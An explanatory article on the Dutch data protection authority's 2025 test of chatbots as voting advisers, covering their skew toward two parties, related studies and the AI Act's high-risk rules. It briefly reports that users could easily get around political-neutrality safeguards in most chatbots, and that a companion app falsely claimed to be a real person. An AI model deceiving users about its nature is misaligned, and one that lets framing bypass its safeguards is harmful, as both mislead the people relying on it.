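# The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 warning against AI chatbots as voting advice

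## Dutch voting aids, the regulator and chatbots before October 2025

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned voters not to ask AI chatbots which party to vote for. The AP had given four chatbots sets of political answers built from two established voting aids, which are online questionnaires that compare a user's views with the recorded positions of parties. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. Millions of Dutch voters were used to getting this kind of advice from a website, though few were asking chatbots for it.

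The electoral system explains much of that habit. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, has 150 members, and parties share the seats in proportion to their national vote, so a party needs only about 0.67% of the vote to win a seat. Fifteen parties won seats in 2023, according to Dutch News' *Stemwijzer launched to guide voters through electoral jungle* (2025). The PVV, the far-right Party for Freedom led by Geert Wilders, left the governing coalition on 3 June 2025, the cabinet fell, and the country voted early, on 29 October. Most parties published their manifestos only in September, which left voters a few weeks to read thousands of pages.

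Many of the parties also resemble one another. *Veelstemmig*, from the Dutch national election study (NKO), ranks the 2025 election among the most volatile since the war, with voters choosing among related parties. When party leaders filled in the StemWijzer voting aid at its launch, Joost Eerdmans of the hardline right-wing JA21 found that his party agreed with the liberal VVD on more than 90% of issues. On a list of 30 statements, that means they differ on at most two. A voter in that part of the spectrum needs help with those two statements, and an adviser that can only roughly tell left from right will not provide it.

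### How StemWijzer and Kieskompas work

StemWijzer began in 1989 as a booklet. Voters read 60 quotations from election programmes and used a scoring table to find which party they had most in common with, according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*. ProDemos, the non-partisan foundation that makes the tool, is partly funded by the interior ministry and parliament. StemWijzer went online in 1998, and voters can still do its arithmetic by hand.

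The work starts months before an election. ProDemos' *Frequently asked questions* for the 2024 European election explained that the editors use manifestos, voter polls and news coverage to write 60 to 70 statements, balanced between left-wing and right-wing topics. Each party marks every statement "agree", "disagree" or "neither" and explains its choice. The editors check the answers against the party's manifesto and raise any inconsistencies with the party. They then cut the list to 30, dropping statements on which too many parties agree, because those would not help anyone choose. ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025) described a similar process for the 2025 edition and stressed that people had made and checked the tool from start to finish, without AI.

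The voter answers the same 30 statements and can mark some as especially important. A party earns one point for each statement on which its answer is identical to the voter's, or two if the voter marked that statement as important. Skipped statements don't count. Answers that are close but not identical earn no points. The Christian Democrats of the CDA point out in a guide to the tool that a party answering "neither" scores zero with a voter who agrees with the statement. The party with the most points tops the list.

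Three statements from the 2025 edition are enough to show the rule at work. The answers here are invented.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building homes on farmland should become easier | agree | agree | neither |
| Illegal residence should become a criminal offence | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Mortgage interest tax relief should end | agree | disagree | agree |
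| **Points** | | **1** | **2** |

Party B wins by two points to one, although its "neither" on farmland earned it no more than "disagree" would have. If the voter cares most about housing and gives the first statement extra weight, Party A's one match counts double and the parties tie at two points each. When the leading parties are within 5% of each other, StemWijzer offers a "shootout" of three to five further statements.

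Under this rule, a voter who copies one party's answers on all 30 statements gets a perfect score for that party, and no other party can equal it unless it gave the same 30 answers. Anyone testing an adviser with copied answers therefore knows the correct result in advance. The AP relied on this when it made voter profiles that each fitted one party.

The newspaper Trouw developed Kieskompas with political scientists. It also starts from statements, but its makers calculate the parties' answers from their election programmes, according to Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave in *The content and formulation of statements in VAAs*. Experts read and code the programmes, and the makers combine the result with the parties' own placement of themselves. The user then sees their position in a political landscape and how close each party is to it.

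Users completed StemWijzer 9.1 million times before the 2023 election. Dutch News put the total for the two tools at 12 million, more than the number of votes cast, though some people filled them in more than once and others could not vote. *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (van de Koppel, 2026), a survey for the interior ministry, found that voters rated the information from voting aids as the most accessible and that from manifestos as the least.

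The voting aids cover different topics, with little overlap. A guide from Utrecht University lists this as one reason their advice sometimes differs, and recommends filling in more than one. ProDemos tells users that there can be very good reasons to vote for a party other than their top match. No outsider checks the tools' quality. Tjebbe van Oostenbruggen, a member for the centrist party NSC, raised this lack of supervision in the Tweede Kamer in June 2024. The government replied that it should not regulate voting aids, partly to protect free speech and partly because a ministry could hardly rule on what a party had meant by its own manifesto. The established aids do offer recorded positions and a published rule, so a user who doubts the result can check it statement by statement.

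### The AP and its algorithm department

The AP enforces privacy law in the Netherlands and coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI. The two jobs overlap because so many algorithms run on personal data. The AP's *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024) discusses a typical case, an algorithm that the city of Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for further investigation. After calibration by machine learning, the algorithm rated an applicant with a debt of about €8,000 as more worth investigating than one with no debts, although people are disqualified from welfare for having too much wealth, not for having debts. The city decided not to use the algorithm because it still had doubts about its fairness. Such a case raises questions of privacy, discrimination and public administration together. The AP observed that organisations using AI usually have to follow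 more than one legal framework, which is a reason to have a regulator that looks across sectors.

The AP department responsible for this work is the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), which monitors how algorithms and AI may affect fundamental rights and public values. It publishes its findings in a periodic report called the RAN, and the chatbot study of October 2025 appeared as a special issue. The AP compiles the RAN every six months to inform, give insight and put subjects on the agenda, according to *In het kort* (2025), its summary of the fourth edition. The RAN is therefore not an enforcement decision, and the AP can use it to issue a warning without finding that a company has broken the law.

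The DCA had written about democracy well before the 2025 campaign. The third edition, from the summer of 2024, has a chapter on AI and the information on which a democracy depends. Much of it concerns deepfakes, deliberate disinformation and the recommendation systems of large platforms, but the AP also described a weakness that would matter for voting advice, which is that generative AI makes up its answers without being able to tell true from false. It wrote that ChatGPT regularly presents incorrect information as fact. The AP was also uneasy about AI summaries replacing search results, because a summary sometimes leaves out its sources, which makes it hard for the reader to check.

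The AP wrote that the extent to which AI was affecting the working of democracy was hard to measure, and concluded that someone should therefore keep monitoring it. That seems right, and it applies equally to chatbots as voting advisers, because it is much easier to show that a chatbot gives bad advice than to show that the advice changed a vote.

The fourth edition, in February 2025, came closer to the method the department would use in October. The DCA no longer described risks from the literature but tested nine chatbot apps as an ordinary user would and recorded their responses. The apps offered friendship or help with mental health, and the DCA checked whether they were open about being AI and how they responded to a user in crisis. One, playing a therapist, told the tester that it was a "100% real live person". The apps hardly ever referred users in crisis to official help.

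### How many voters were asking chatbots

The best figures on demand for AI voting advice come from a survey of 1,220 people in the LISS panel, a standing panel of Dutch respondents. Before the election, researchers in AlgoSoc, a consortium of five Dutch universities, asked them how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% thought it likely, 13% were undecided and 77% thought it unlikely, with large differences by age.

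| Age | Likely | Perhaps | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

So more than a third of the youngest group did not rule it out. De León, Votta and colleagues (2025), who wrote up the survey, extrapolated the 10% to roughly 1.8 million citizens. That looks too high, since it is about a tenth of all inhabitants, including children. A tenth of eligible voters would be nearer 1.3 million. However, the researchers suspect that some respondents were embarrassed to admit to the idea, which would make the true share higher than 10%.

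The question was also broader than the AP's concern. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a party's housing policy is seeking advice on an election issue, but may never ask which party to choose. The answers also record what people expected to do, not what they did. I read the 10% as a rough measure of openness to the idea.

Other figures also suggest that chatbot use is a minority habit, more common among the young. The AP's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) cites research in which 11% of people aged 18 to 34 used chatbots for news, against 5% of the Dutch population as a whole. The public broadcaster was still voters' main source of information during the campaign, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026). But even a small number of users can matter where a fraction of a percent of the vote wins a seat. Chatbot users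 may also have little time to check the advice they get. Use of StemWijzer always peaks on the day before an election, and de León and colleagues expect chatbot use to follow the same pattern.

### Testing a model's opinions and testing its advice

Researchers had been studying the politics of chatbots for several years by then, mostly by asking the models for their own opinions. To measure a model's political leaning, a researcher gives it the statements from a voting aid and calculates which party best fits its replies, as if a voter had given them. A matching test measures the model's errors in advising voters. The researcher gives the model a voter's views, asks which party suits that voter, and compares the reply with the party that the voting aid would name.

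A model whose own answers lean left could still correctly match a conservative voter with a party, because it only needs to know the parties' positions and compare them with the voter's. Errors about those positions could lead even a model with no political leaning to give wrong matches. A left-leaning result on an opinion test is therefore a reason to examine a chatbot's voting advice, but it doesn't reliably predict how accurate that advice will be.

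In February 2025, a German study by Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested AI models in the weeks before the federal election. It used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, the German counterpart of StemWijzer. The researchers first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek whether their view of each statement was favourable, unfavourable or neutral. They put each question to each model five times and scored the replies with the Wahl-O-Mat's formula. Average agreement was 79% with the Greens, 77% with the social democratic SPD and 76% with the Left Party. It was 47% with the centre-right CDU, 45% with the liberal FDP and 28% with the far-right AfD.

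DeepSeek V3 at first replied that as an AI it had no personal views, and gave its opinions only after the researchers told it to assume the role of a voter. They sometimes had to ask ChatGPT to behave like a human. All three models leaned the same way, which agrees with earlier research, including work with Dutch questionnaires, but the researchers observed this leaning under conditions that a voter looking for advice would seldom create.

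In the second half of the study, Dormuth and colleagues examined two AI tools built to inform German voters, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE. Both retrieve passages from party manifestos and use a language model to write an answer from them. The researchers asked each tool where five parties stood on each of the 38 statements, and compared the replies with the positions the parties had given the Wahl-O-Mat. Wahl.Chat's replies differed from the party's stated position in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%.

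Those percentages include both serious and minor errors. Wahl.Chat gave the direct opposite of a party's position in only 5.5% of cases; in most of the other errors, either the party or the tool was neutral and the other was not. In one of the direct reversals, the FDP wanted new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels to remain legal, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's enthusiasm for climate-friendly innovation that it would probably be against this. The WAHLWEISE figure should be read with even more caution, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer, or a reply that the party had no clear stance, as "neutral". Many of its mismatches were therefore failures to answer, which are less likely to mislead voters than false answers.

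The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. When the researchers dropped "neutral" from the options and asked simply whether the party agreed or not, WAHLWEISE's answer changed to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement. Results also shifted over time. Wahl.Chat gave a different answer about Chinese electric cars two days later, and spot checks shortly before the election did not reproduce some of the earlier findings. Any test of a chatbot's political advice faces the same difficulty, so a test that uses one wording on one day should carry less weight than one that varies both.

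Even so, a tool that misreports party positions this often has a poor basis for recommending a party. Dormuth and colleagues did not test such recommendations. They examined the political positions that models expressed and those that voting tools attributed to parties. The AP's test, by contrast, gave chatbots a voter's answers and asked them to name the best party.

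## The October 2025 test: design and results

During the 2025 campaign, Dutch media reported that voters were asking chatbots for advice and sometimes getting slanted, random or wrong answers. The AP tested how four chatbots behaved in that role: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It published the design and results in the RAN special *AI-chatbots als stemhulp* ("AI chatbots as voting aids") and summarised them in the sixth edition of the RAN in February 2026.

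### From statements to a top three

The AP used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to make voter profiles that each fitted one party. It gave the profiles to the chatbots and asked which three parties suited each one best. It then compared the advice with the party that each profile was made to fit.

The test takes its right answers from the voting aids, so it measures how far a chatbot's advice differs from theirs. It can't show that the voting aids give good advice.

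News reports differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, gives 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in all. Both could be right if the AP made 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, for a total of 1,500 per aid, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. The percentages can be interpreted without knowing the total, as long as every party had the same number of profiles.

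Each voting aid holds only one set of answers per party, so to reach two hundred profiles per party, the AP must have either used the same set many times or changed some of the answers. Changing answers makes a profile more like a real voter, since few people agree with a party on everything, but it also makes it less certain which party should come first. JA21 and the VVD were so close in StemWijzer that changing two answers could turn a perfect VVD profile into a perfect JA21 one. This uncertainty can't excuse the worst results, though, because the AP wrote in its press release, *AP warns* (2025), that some parties almost never came first even when the input exactly matched their views.

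In the press release and the later summary, the AP left out the exact prompts, the model versions, the web-search settings and the number of repetitions. It also did not say whether any chatbot refused to answer, or how it would have counted a refusal. These details matter because the wording of prompts substantially changed the replies in the German study by Dormuth and colleagues.

Web search matters because a model without it would have had to rely on training data that probably predated the September manifestos. With web access, a model could give different answers on different days. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) examined which web pages four models cited when recommending parties in the week of Japan's February 2026 election. Depending on the policy issue, only 2.7% to 8.8% of the pages were cited on every day of the sample. Different pages can lead to the same recommendation,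 so the AP's results may well have been stable, but only repeated runs on several days could confirm that.

### Which parties came first

The first choice was PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, which adds up to 55%, presumably because of rounding. The combined share was over 80% for one of the four chatbots, which the AP did not name in its press release.

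The AP described the results for most other parties in words. The table shows these descriptions alongside the share each party would have received if the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party.

| Party | First choices in the AP's test | With perfect matching |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | about 30% | 6.7% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | about 25% | 6.7% |
| JA21 | surprisingly often | 6.7% |
| D66, SP, VVD, PvdD | much less often than the top two | 6.7% each |
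| BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK | almost never | 6.7% each |

The parties that the chatbots almost never put first have little in common. BBB is a farmers' party, the CDA is Christian democratic, the SGP is orthodox Protestant, and DENK draws much of its support from voters with a migration background. D66 (social liberal), the SP (socialist) and the PvdD (the Party for the Animals) did somewhat better. The chatbots often put JA21 first, even though it is a fairly young party with less media coverage than its rivals.

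### What 56% means

If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together accounted for two fifteenths of them, or 13.3%. A chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have put one of these two parties first in 13.3% of cases. The real figure was 56%. Even on the generous assumption that every PVV profile and every GroenLinks-PvdA profile got the right answer, the remaining first choices for those parties were mistakes:

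56% − 13.3% = 42.7%

So at least about 43 in every 100 profiles wrongly went to one of the two parties. The number of errors was higher if a chatbot sent some PVV profiles elsewhere, and the calculation also leaves out any confusion among the other 13 parties.

The odds look worse for a voter who fits one of those 13 parties. Their profiles made up 86.7% of the total, and at least 42.7 percentage points of that, or nearly half, went to PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. For the chatbot with a combined share of over 80%, the same calculation gives more than three quarters.

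One bad chatbot doesn't explain the overall result. If the 56% is a simple average over four chatbots and one scored 80%, the other three averaged about 48%, still more than three times the 13.3% of a perfect matcher.

A chatbot naming parties at random would also reach 13.3%, so a low combined share would not prove that a chatbot makes few errors, although a high one does prove that it makes many. The chatbots' accuracy is the proportion of profiles that got their own party back, which the AP did not give in its press release. The 56% implies that this proportion was at most about 57%.

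The right comparison for the 56% is 13.3%, the share of the AP's profiles for which a perfect chatbot would name PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. The profiles gave the PVV and the SGP the same weight, although far more people support the PVV. Forecasters expected PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats, with about 36% of the vote between them. A perfect chatbot would therefore name one of the two to roughly 36% of a representative group of voters, assuming that people vote for the party they agree with most. Comparing the 56% with this figure makes the chatbots seem to exaggerate by only about half, because it ignores the equal weighting of parties in the AP's profiles.

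For the same reason, the test's error rate does not carry over directly to the public. If chatbots always advised supporters of the two big parties correctly, and wrongly sent nearly half of everyone else to one of those two, about 31 in 100 real voters would be sent to the wrong party, because 64% of them support other parties. Under the test's equal weighting, the figure would be 43. This illustration is rough, since some parties' profiles surely fared worse than others, but it shows that equal weighting overstates the overall error rate for actual voters. The chance of a wrong answer for a CDA or SGP voter, however, stays the same.

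### The vacuum-cleaner effect

The chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative profiles to the PVV, drawing in profiles from smaller parties with similar positions. The AP called this a vacuum-cleaner effect. It also plotted the average gap between the advice and the original profiles, and concluded that the chatbots presented the political landscape as simpler and more polarised than it is.

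The word "polarised" can mislead, because profiles did not always move outwards, although Al Jazeera wrote that the chatbots favoured parties on the fringes. The SP stands to the left of GroenLinks-PvdA on economic issues and also came first much less often, so at least some of its profiles probably moved towards the centre. The chatbots lost the variety within each half of the spectrum, as well as most of the middle.

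The effect is hard to reconcile with the AP's statement in its press release that the chatbots came up with the same two parties "regardless of the user's question or command". Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* has the same phrase in the original Dutch ("ongeacht de vraag of opdracht van de gebruiker"), so the translator did not introduce it. Taken literally, the phrase means that the input made no difference, so a right-wing profile would have had the same 25% chance of being sent to GroenLinks-PvdA as a left-wing one. By the AP's own account, however, the chatbots mostly sent left-wing profiles to left-wing parties and right-wing profiles to right-wing parties. They evidently used the answers they received to choose a side of the political spectrum, but were poor at choosing a party within it.

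The totals alone could not have shown whether a chatbot ignored the profile or read it crudely, because either could produce 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Only a breakdown by profile can distinguish the two. The phrase could also be read more charitably, to mean that the AP tried several wordings of its request and found the same two parties on top each time. That would be a useful finding about the stability of the results, but the AP did not explain the phrase that way.

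Voters might notice and ignore obviously random advice, but a Christian democrat who is recommended a right-wing party may find the advice plausible because the general direction seems about right, and never learn that another party was a closer match.

### Why the chatbots favoured two parties

The AP attributed the skew to how chatbots work and stressed that the bots were not deliberately biased, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The press release points to training data that nobody can check and to information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date. Van der Burgt added that language models are statistical machines that predict missing words, so for someone at one end of the political spectrum, a model may pick a party on that side that "seems like a safe choice". Van der Burgt also said that models can fail to distinguish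 parties that agree on most issues but not all.

Both of van der Burgt's ideas are needed to explain why one party collects its neighbours' profiles. If a chatbot only confused neighbouring parties, it would match about as many PVV profiles to JA21 as JA21 profiles to the PVV, and the totals would stay roughly even. Something must also make it choose one party more often in doubtful cases. Prominence is an obvious candidate, because a chatbot is more likely to continue a sentence about right-wing politics with a party that appears more often in its training data.

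Prominence doesn't explain all the results, however. JA21 did well with little media coverage. The CDA did very badly, although The Jakarta Post reported that it and GroenLinks-PvdA were closing in on the PVV in the polls. The AP's explanation could still hold for the CDA if the models had learned about Dutch politics from older texts that showed the party in decline. To judge that, one would have to know the model versions and whether they searched the web.

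The results are evidence against a simple left-wing bias. If the left-leaning opinions that Dormuth and colleagues had recorded determined the chatbots' advice, GroenLinks-PvdA should have come first far more often than the PVV, but the PVV came first slightly more often.

The AP's test could not establish the cause of the skew, because it recorded only what went into the chatbots and what came out. Van der Burgt acknowledged that neither the AP nor the public nor journalists could work out exactly why a chatbot gives a certain answer. But an experimenter can still narrow the possibilities without looking inside a model. The AP could have included all 15 parties' recorded answers in the prompt along with the voter's. If the skew then disappeared, the chatbots had probably lacked accurate knowledge of the parties' positions. If it remained, the AP could have replaced the party names with neutral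 labels such as "Party A". If that removed the skew, it would have come from associations with the names. If the skew persisted, that would suggest the models were bad at comparing 30 answers with 15 lists.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, later used neutral labels in this way on a related task. They gave three newer models short passages about parties' positions, drawn from StemWijzer and its German counterpart, and asked where a party stood. They scored the replies for accuracy, neutral language and appropriate certainty. In the German part of the study, the models averaged 97% when the evidence was clear, 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, and 80% when they added a contradictory one. The failures changed with the party labels, so the researchers attribute them partly to expectations about parties that the models learned in training.

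This supports the AP's general idea that a model falls back on associations when it lacks clear evidence. The support is indirect because reporting one party's position is easier than choosing among 15 parties, and because Peters and colleagues tested different models. Their figures also suggest a remedy, which is to give the model the parties' positions instead of relying on its memory.

### Limits of the method

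The AP's profiles made it possible to score the answers, but few people talk to a chatbot by listing their views on 30 statements. A real user might mention rent, asylum and the price of groceries, then ask which party to choose. Having so little information may make it even harder for the chatbot to distinguish between similar parties. But people also reveal things that a list of policy answers leaves out. For example, an orthodox Protestant's mention of going to church twice on Sunday points strongly to the SGP. The test can't show which effect is larger. As a compromise between constructed profiles and real conversations, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) later used the preferences of 6,022 real German survey respondents.

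The AP also treated one party as correct for each profile. That is reasonable when a profile exactly copies a party's answers, but the best match for a mixed profile depends partly on the voting aid's design. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a review of research on voting methods, describes work on the Swiss voting aid Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of similarity substantially changed the recommendations. Some of the chatbots' apparent errors may therefore have been defensible. But defensible disagreements should be spread over many parties, so they are unlikely to explain why the chatbots favoured the same two so often.

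The emphasis on first choices may also make the advice look worse than it was. The AP asked for three parties, and a voter who sees the CDA in second place can still read about it. For such a voter, a fairer measure would be how often the right party appeared in the top three. The order still matters, because many people who ask for a recommendation will look mainly at the first name.

The results describe four chatbots as they were in the autumn of 2025. Companies update chatbots often and without much notice, so the 56% figure and the other percentages may soon be out of date. Later versions could do better or worse, and the weakness is worth testing for again.

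The AP tested the advice chatbots gave, not whether that advice changed anyone's vote. D66 became the largest party in the election eight days after the warning, although the chatbots had put it first much less often than the two parties they favoured most. The NKO found that 40% of voters chose their party on election day or in the few days before, and that D66 did well among them. D66's win doesn't show that chatbots had no influence, because only a small minority of voters were likely to consult them and D66 might have won by more without them. To measure an effect, researchers would have to know which party a chatbot recommended to each voter, how that voter had intended to vote before asking, and how they voted.

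## The warning of 21 October 2025 and the reactions to it

Based on its test, the AP urged voters not to use AI chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies behind the chatbots to prevent such use. Neither request was binding. The AP did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and no Dutch regulator yet had the power to enforce the request to the companies.

### The AP's reasons

Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, argued that a chatbot may steer voters, without their knowledge, to a party that does not best match their preferences, and that this harms the integrity of free and fair elections. Verdier also objected that the way chatbots work is "neither transparent nor verifiable", in Al Jazeera's translation.

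A company could answer the first objection by making its chatbot more accurate, and the AP allowed for this when it wrote that chatbots are "not currently suitable" as voting aids. Better accuracy would not answer the second objection, because a voter who got the right party from a chatbot still could not check the result. StemWijzer users can check theirs by recounting the points. Verdier gave the lack of transparency as the reason for the warning, so greater accuracy alone would probably not satisfy the AP.

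Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the AP, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots already decline to help with improvised weapons and questions about mental health. Van der Burgt wanted "the same sort of mechanism" for voting advice. The weapons example shows that companies can build refusals when they want to. Mental health is a less convincing example, because the companion apps in the AP's earlier test hardly ever referred users in crisis to official help. Those apps were different products, but their results suggest that refusals and referrals are less dependable than van der Burgt implied.

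Refusing to give voting advice should also be easier than refusing to help with weapons. A company that wants to keep bomb-making instructions from people has to stop determined users who keep rephrasing the question. The AP was worried about voters who follow bad advice without realising it is bad. Most of these voters would learn from a refusal that the chatbot is unsuitable for voting advice, even if a determined user could get around the refusal.

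### The companies' policies

The coverage by Reuters, Al Jazeera, Euronews and DutchNews.nl contains no response from OpenAI, Google, xAI or Mistral to the study. It is therefore unclear whether any of these companies disputed the results or changed its chatbot because of them.

In 2024 Google said it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer, and OpenAI barred people from using its models to build tools for political campaigning. OpenAI's rule did not cover voters who asked ChatGPT which party to choose. In the sixth edition of the RAN, the AP wrote that providers had announced measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but that these measures often did not work.

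Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* seems to give a better report of Gemini, which was also one of the four chatbots in the AP's test. Researchers at the American think tank gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that most had safeguards against taking political sides, but that users could easily get around them, except in Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

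The two results are compatible, because in a quiz the chatbot gives its own opinions, whereas the AP gave it a voter's opinions and asked for the best match. A safeguard that stops a model from expressing political views may not block a request that looks like a neutral comparison. This is an inference, since the AP did not publish how often each chatbot refused, but it would explain how a company can sincerely call its chatbot politically neutral while the chatbot tells people which party to vote for.

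The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) reported in July that companies design chatbots to avoid expressing political opinions, but that voters were using them to research candidates anyway. Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests, photographed the ballot and asked Claude for help.

The four companies had also made commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI models, which asks developers to reduce risks to society and to people's rights. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote* (2025), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code and xAI only parts of it. A company can keep such a general commitment without making its chatbot decline to name a party. The AP could appeal to the code's aims, but would struggle to find that specific duty in it.

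### Whether a general chatbot is a high-risk system

The AP also wrote that AI systems that give voting advice should begin to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, for example on accuracy and consistency. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems on the market under strict conditions. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk.

Point 8(b) of that list, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers any AI system "intended to be used for influencing" the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote in one. It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign. According to *Recital 62*, on the European Commission's website, the lawmakers wanted to protect the right to vote from undue outside interference and to prevent harm to democracy and the rule of law.

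The AP's claim depends on the word "intended". Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. OpenAI and Mistral sell general assistants, and the AP wrote in its press release that chatbots "were not developed as voting aids". The AP meant this as a criticism, but on a narrow reading of the Act, a company could use the same point as its best defence.

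In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which it opened for consultation. The European Partnership for Democracy, a Brussels-based network of organisations that support democracy, analysed the draft in *Intentionality Unlocked*. The table shows how the draft would treat different systems, according to that analysis.

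| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| AI tool that asks for a voter's views and names the closest party | Yes |
| Campaign chatbot that tries to win support for a candidate | Yes |
| General chatbot that replies that it cannot give voting advice | No |
| General chatbot that gives only neutral facts about elections | No |
| General chatbot that names a party when asked | Apparently yes |

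The last row is the Partnership's interpretation. The Commission exempts general-purpose systems that have "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections, and the Partnership concludes that a chatbot without them could count as a voting aid. The Partnership welcomed this but found it "somewhat buried" in the draft. It asked the Commission to state the rule explicitly and specify which safeguards would be enough.

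If the final guidelines keep this approach, the AP's claim will largely hold. Companies would then have to either make their chatbots decline to give voting advice or meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Most would presumably choose the first option, which is what the AP had asked for.

A company could still challenge this reading in court, where the guidelines would not bind the judges. The Commission's own draft requires a system to be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". A general chatbot with no safeguards seems to be only incidentally capable of such influence, and failing to prevent a use is not the same as intending it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider did not intend but should have expected. Providers of high-risk systems must manage such misuse, but it doesn't by itself make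 a system high-risk. The Commission could reply that a company has in effect accepted this purpose if it knows people ask its chatbot for voting advice and lets it keep answering. That argument is reasonable but stretches the ordinary meaning of "intended".

The established voting aids would probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) first require a system to be an AI system. StemWijzer is unlikely to qualify because it follows a fixed scoring rule that a voter can apply by hand. The AP made a different distinction in its press release, writing that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice but show which parties best fit the user's preferences. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the Commission describes a voting advice application in almost the same way, as a tool that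 compares a voter's answers with party positions and presents the closest match. The better reason for treating StemWijzer differently from chatbots is that a voter can check its result.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027, which is after the Dutch provincial elections of March 2027.

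Systems already on the market also have a grace period. The amending law clarifies its scope, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The grace period ends when a provider significantly changes a system's design. Companies update their chatbots so often that it may not protect them for long, although they could dispute which updates are significant. In February 2026, the AP had opposed a delay, arguing that companies would feel less urgency to prepare.

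### Reactions in the press and at universities

Foreign reporters emphasised different parts of the story than Dutch ones did. DutchNews.nl wrote that the two parties "hoovered up" preferences on the left and right, and stressed that chatbots are unreliable. Al Jazeera's subheading mentioned only that chatbots were leading voters to the hard-right PVV, although GroenLinks-PvdA came first almost as often. A report by the French news agency AFP, carried in The Jakarta Post, said that the chatbots tended to recommend parties on the left or the far right.

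*Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (Parodi and Sterling, 2025), a Reuters report, described the two as major parties on opposite ends of the spectrum, with 20% and 16% in the polls. This description could suggest that the chatbots favour large parties, whereas the AFP report suggests that they favour extremes. The AP's totals fit either explanation, because the party the chatbots favoured most on each side was also the largest there in the polls.

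The newspaper NRC made the strongest claim in its headline, *Chatbots zijn populair als bron voor stemadvies* ("Chatbots are popular as a source of voting advice"). The article (Nugteren, 2025) also quoted a description of chatbots as "an enormous threat to democracy". The headline is hard to reconcile with the LISS survey, in which 77% thought it unlikely that they would ask AI for election advice. Parodi and Sterling were more careful, noting that the AP had spoken of a growing number of users without giving a figure.

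Dutch academics mostly supported the warning. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) called the AP's results clear and cited them as a reason to avoid chatbots. Gabi Schaap of Radboud University also backed the AP, but explained that asking AI is attractive because it saves a lot of time and people like to get the best result for the least effort. Even after the warning, a voter who has put off the decision until the last evening will find it easier to ask a chatbot one question than to answer 30.

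None of these reporters and academics disputed the AP's method or its authority to speak on the subject, though there were grounds for doing so. The AP had left important details of the test out of its press release, and it was a privacy regulator commenting, in the last full week of a campaign, on how software treated named parties. The government had also argued in 2024 that it should not regulate voting aids, partly to protect free speech. However, the AP's job includes supervising algorithms across sectors, the AP did not recommend a party, and a warning after the election would have come too late to help the voters concerned.

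### The case for limited use

Some researchers wanted chatbots to help voters without choosing for them. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher in computer science at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that asking ChatGPT for the best party just before voting is "a hard no". Zhu advised users to ask for information about parties instead of a recommendation.

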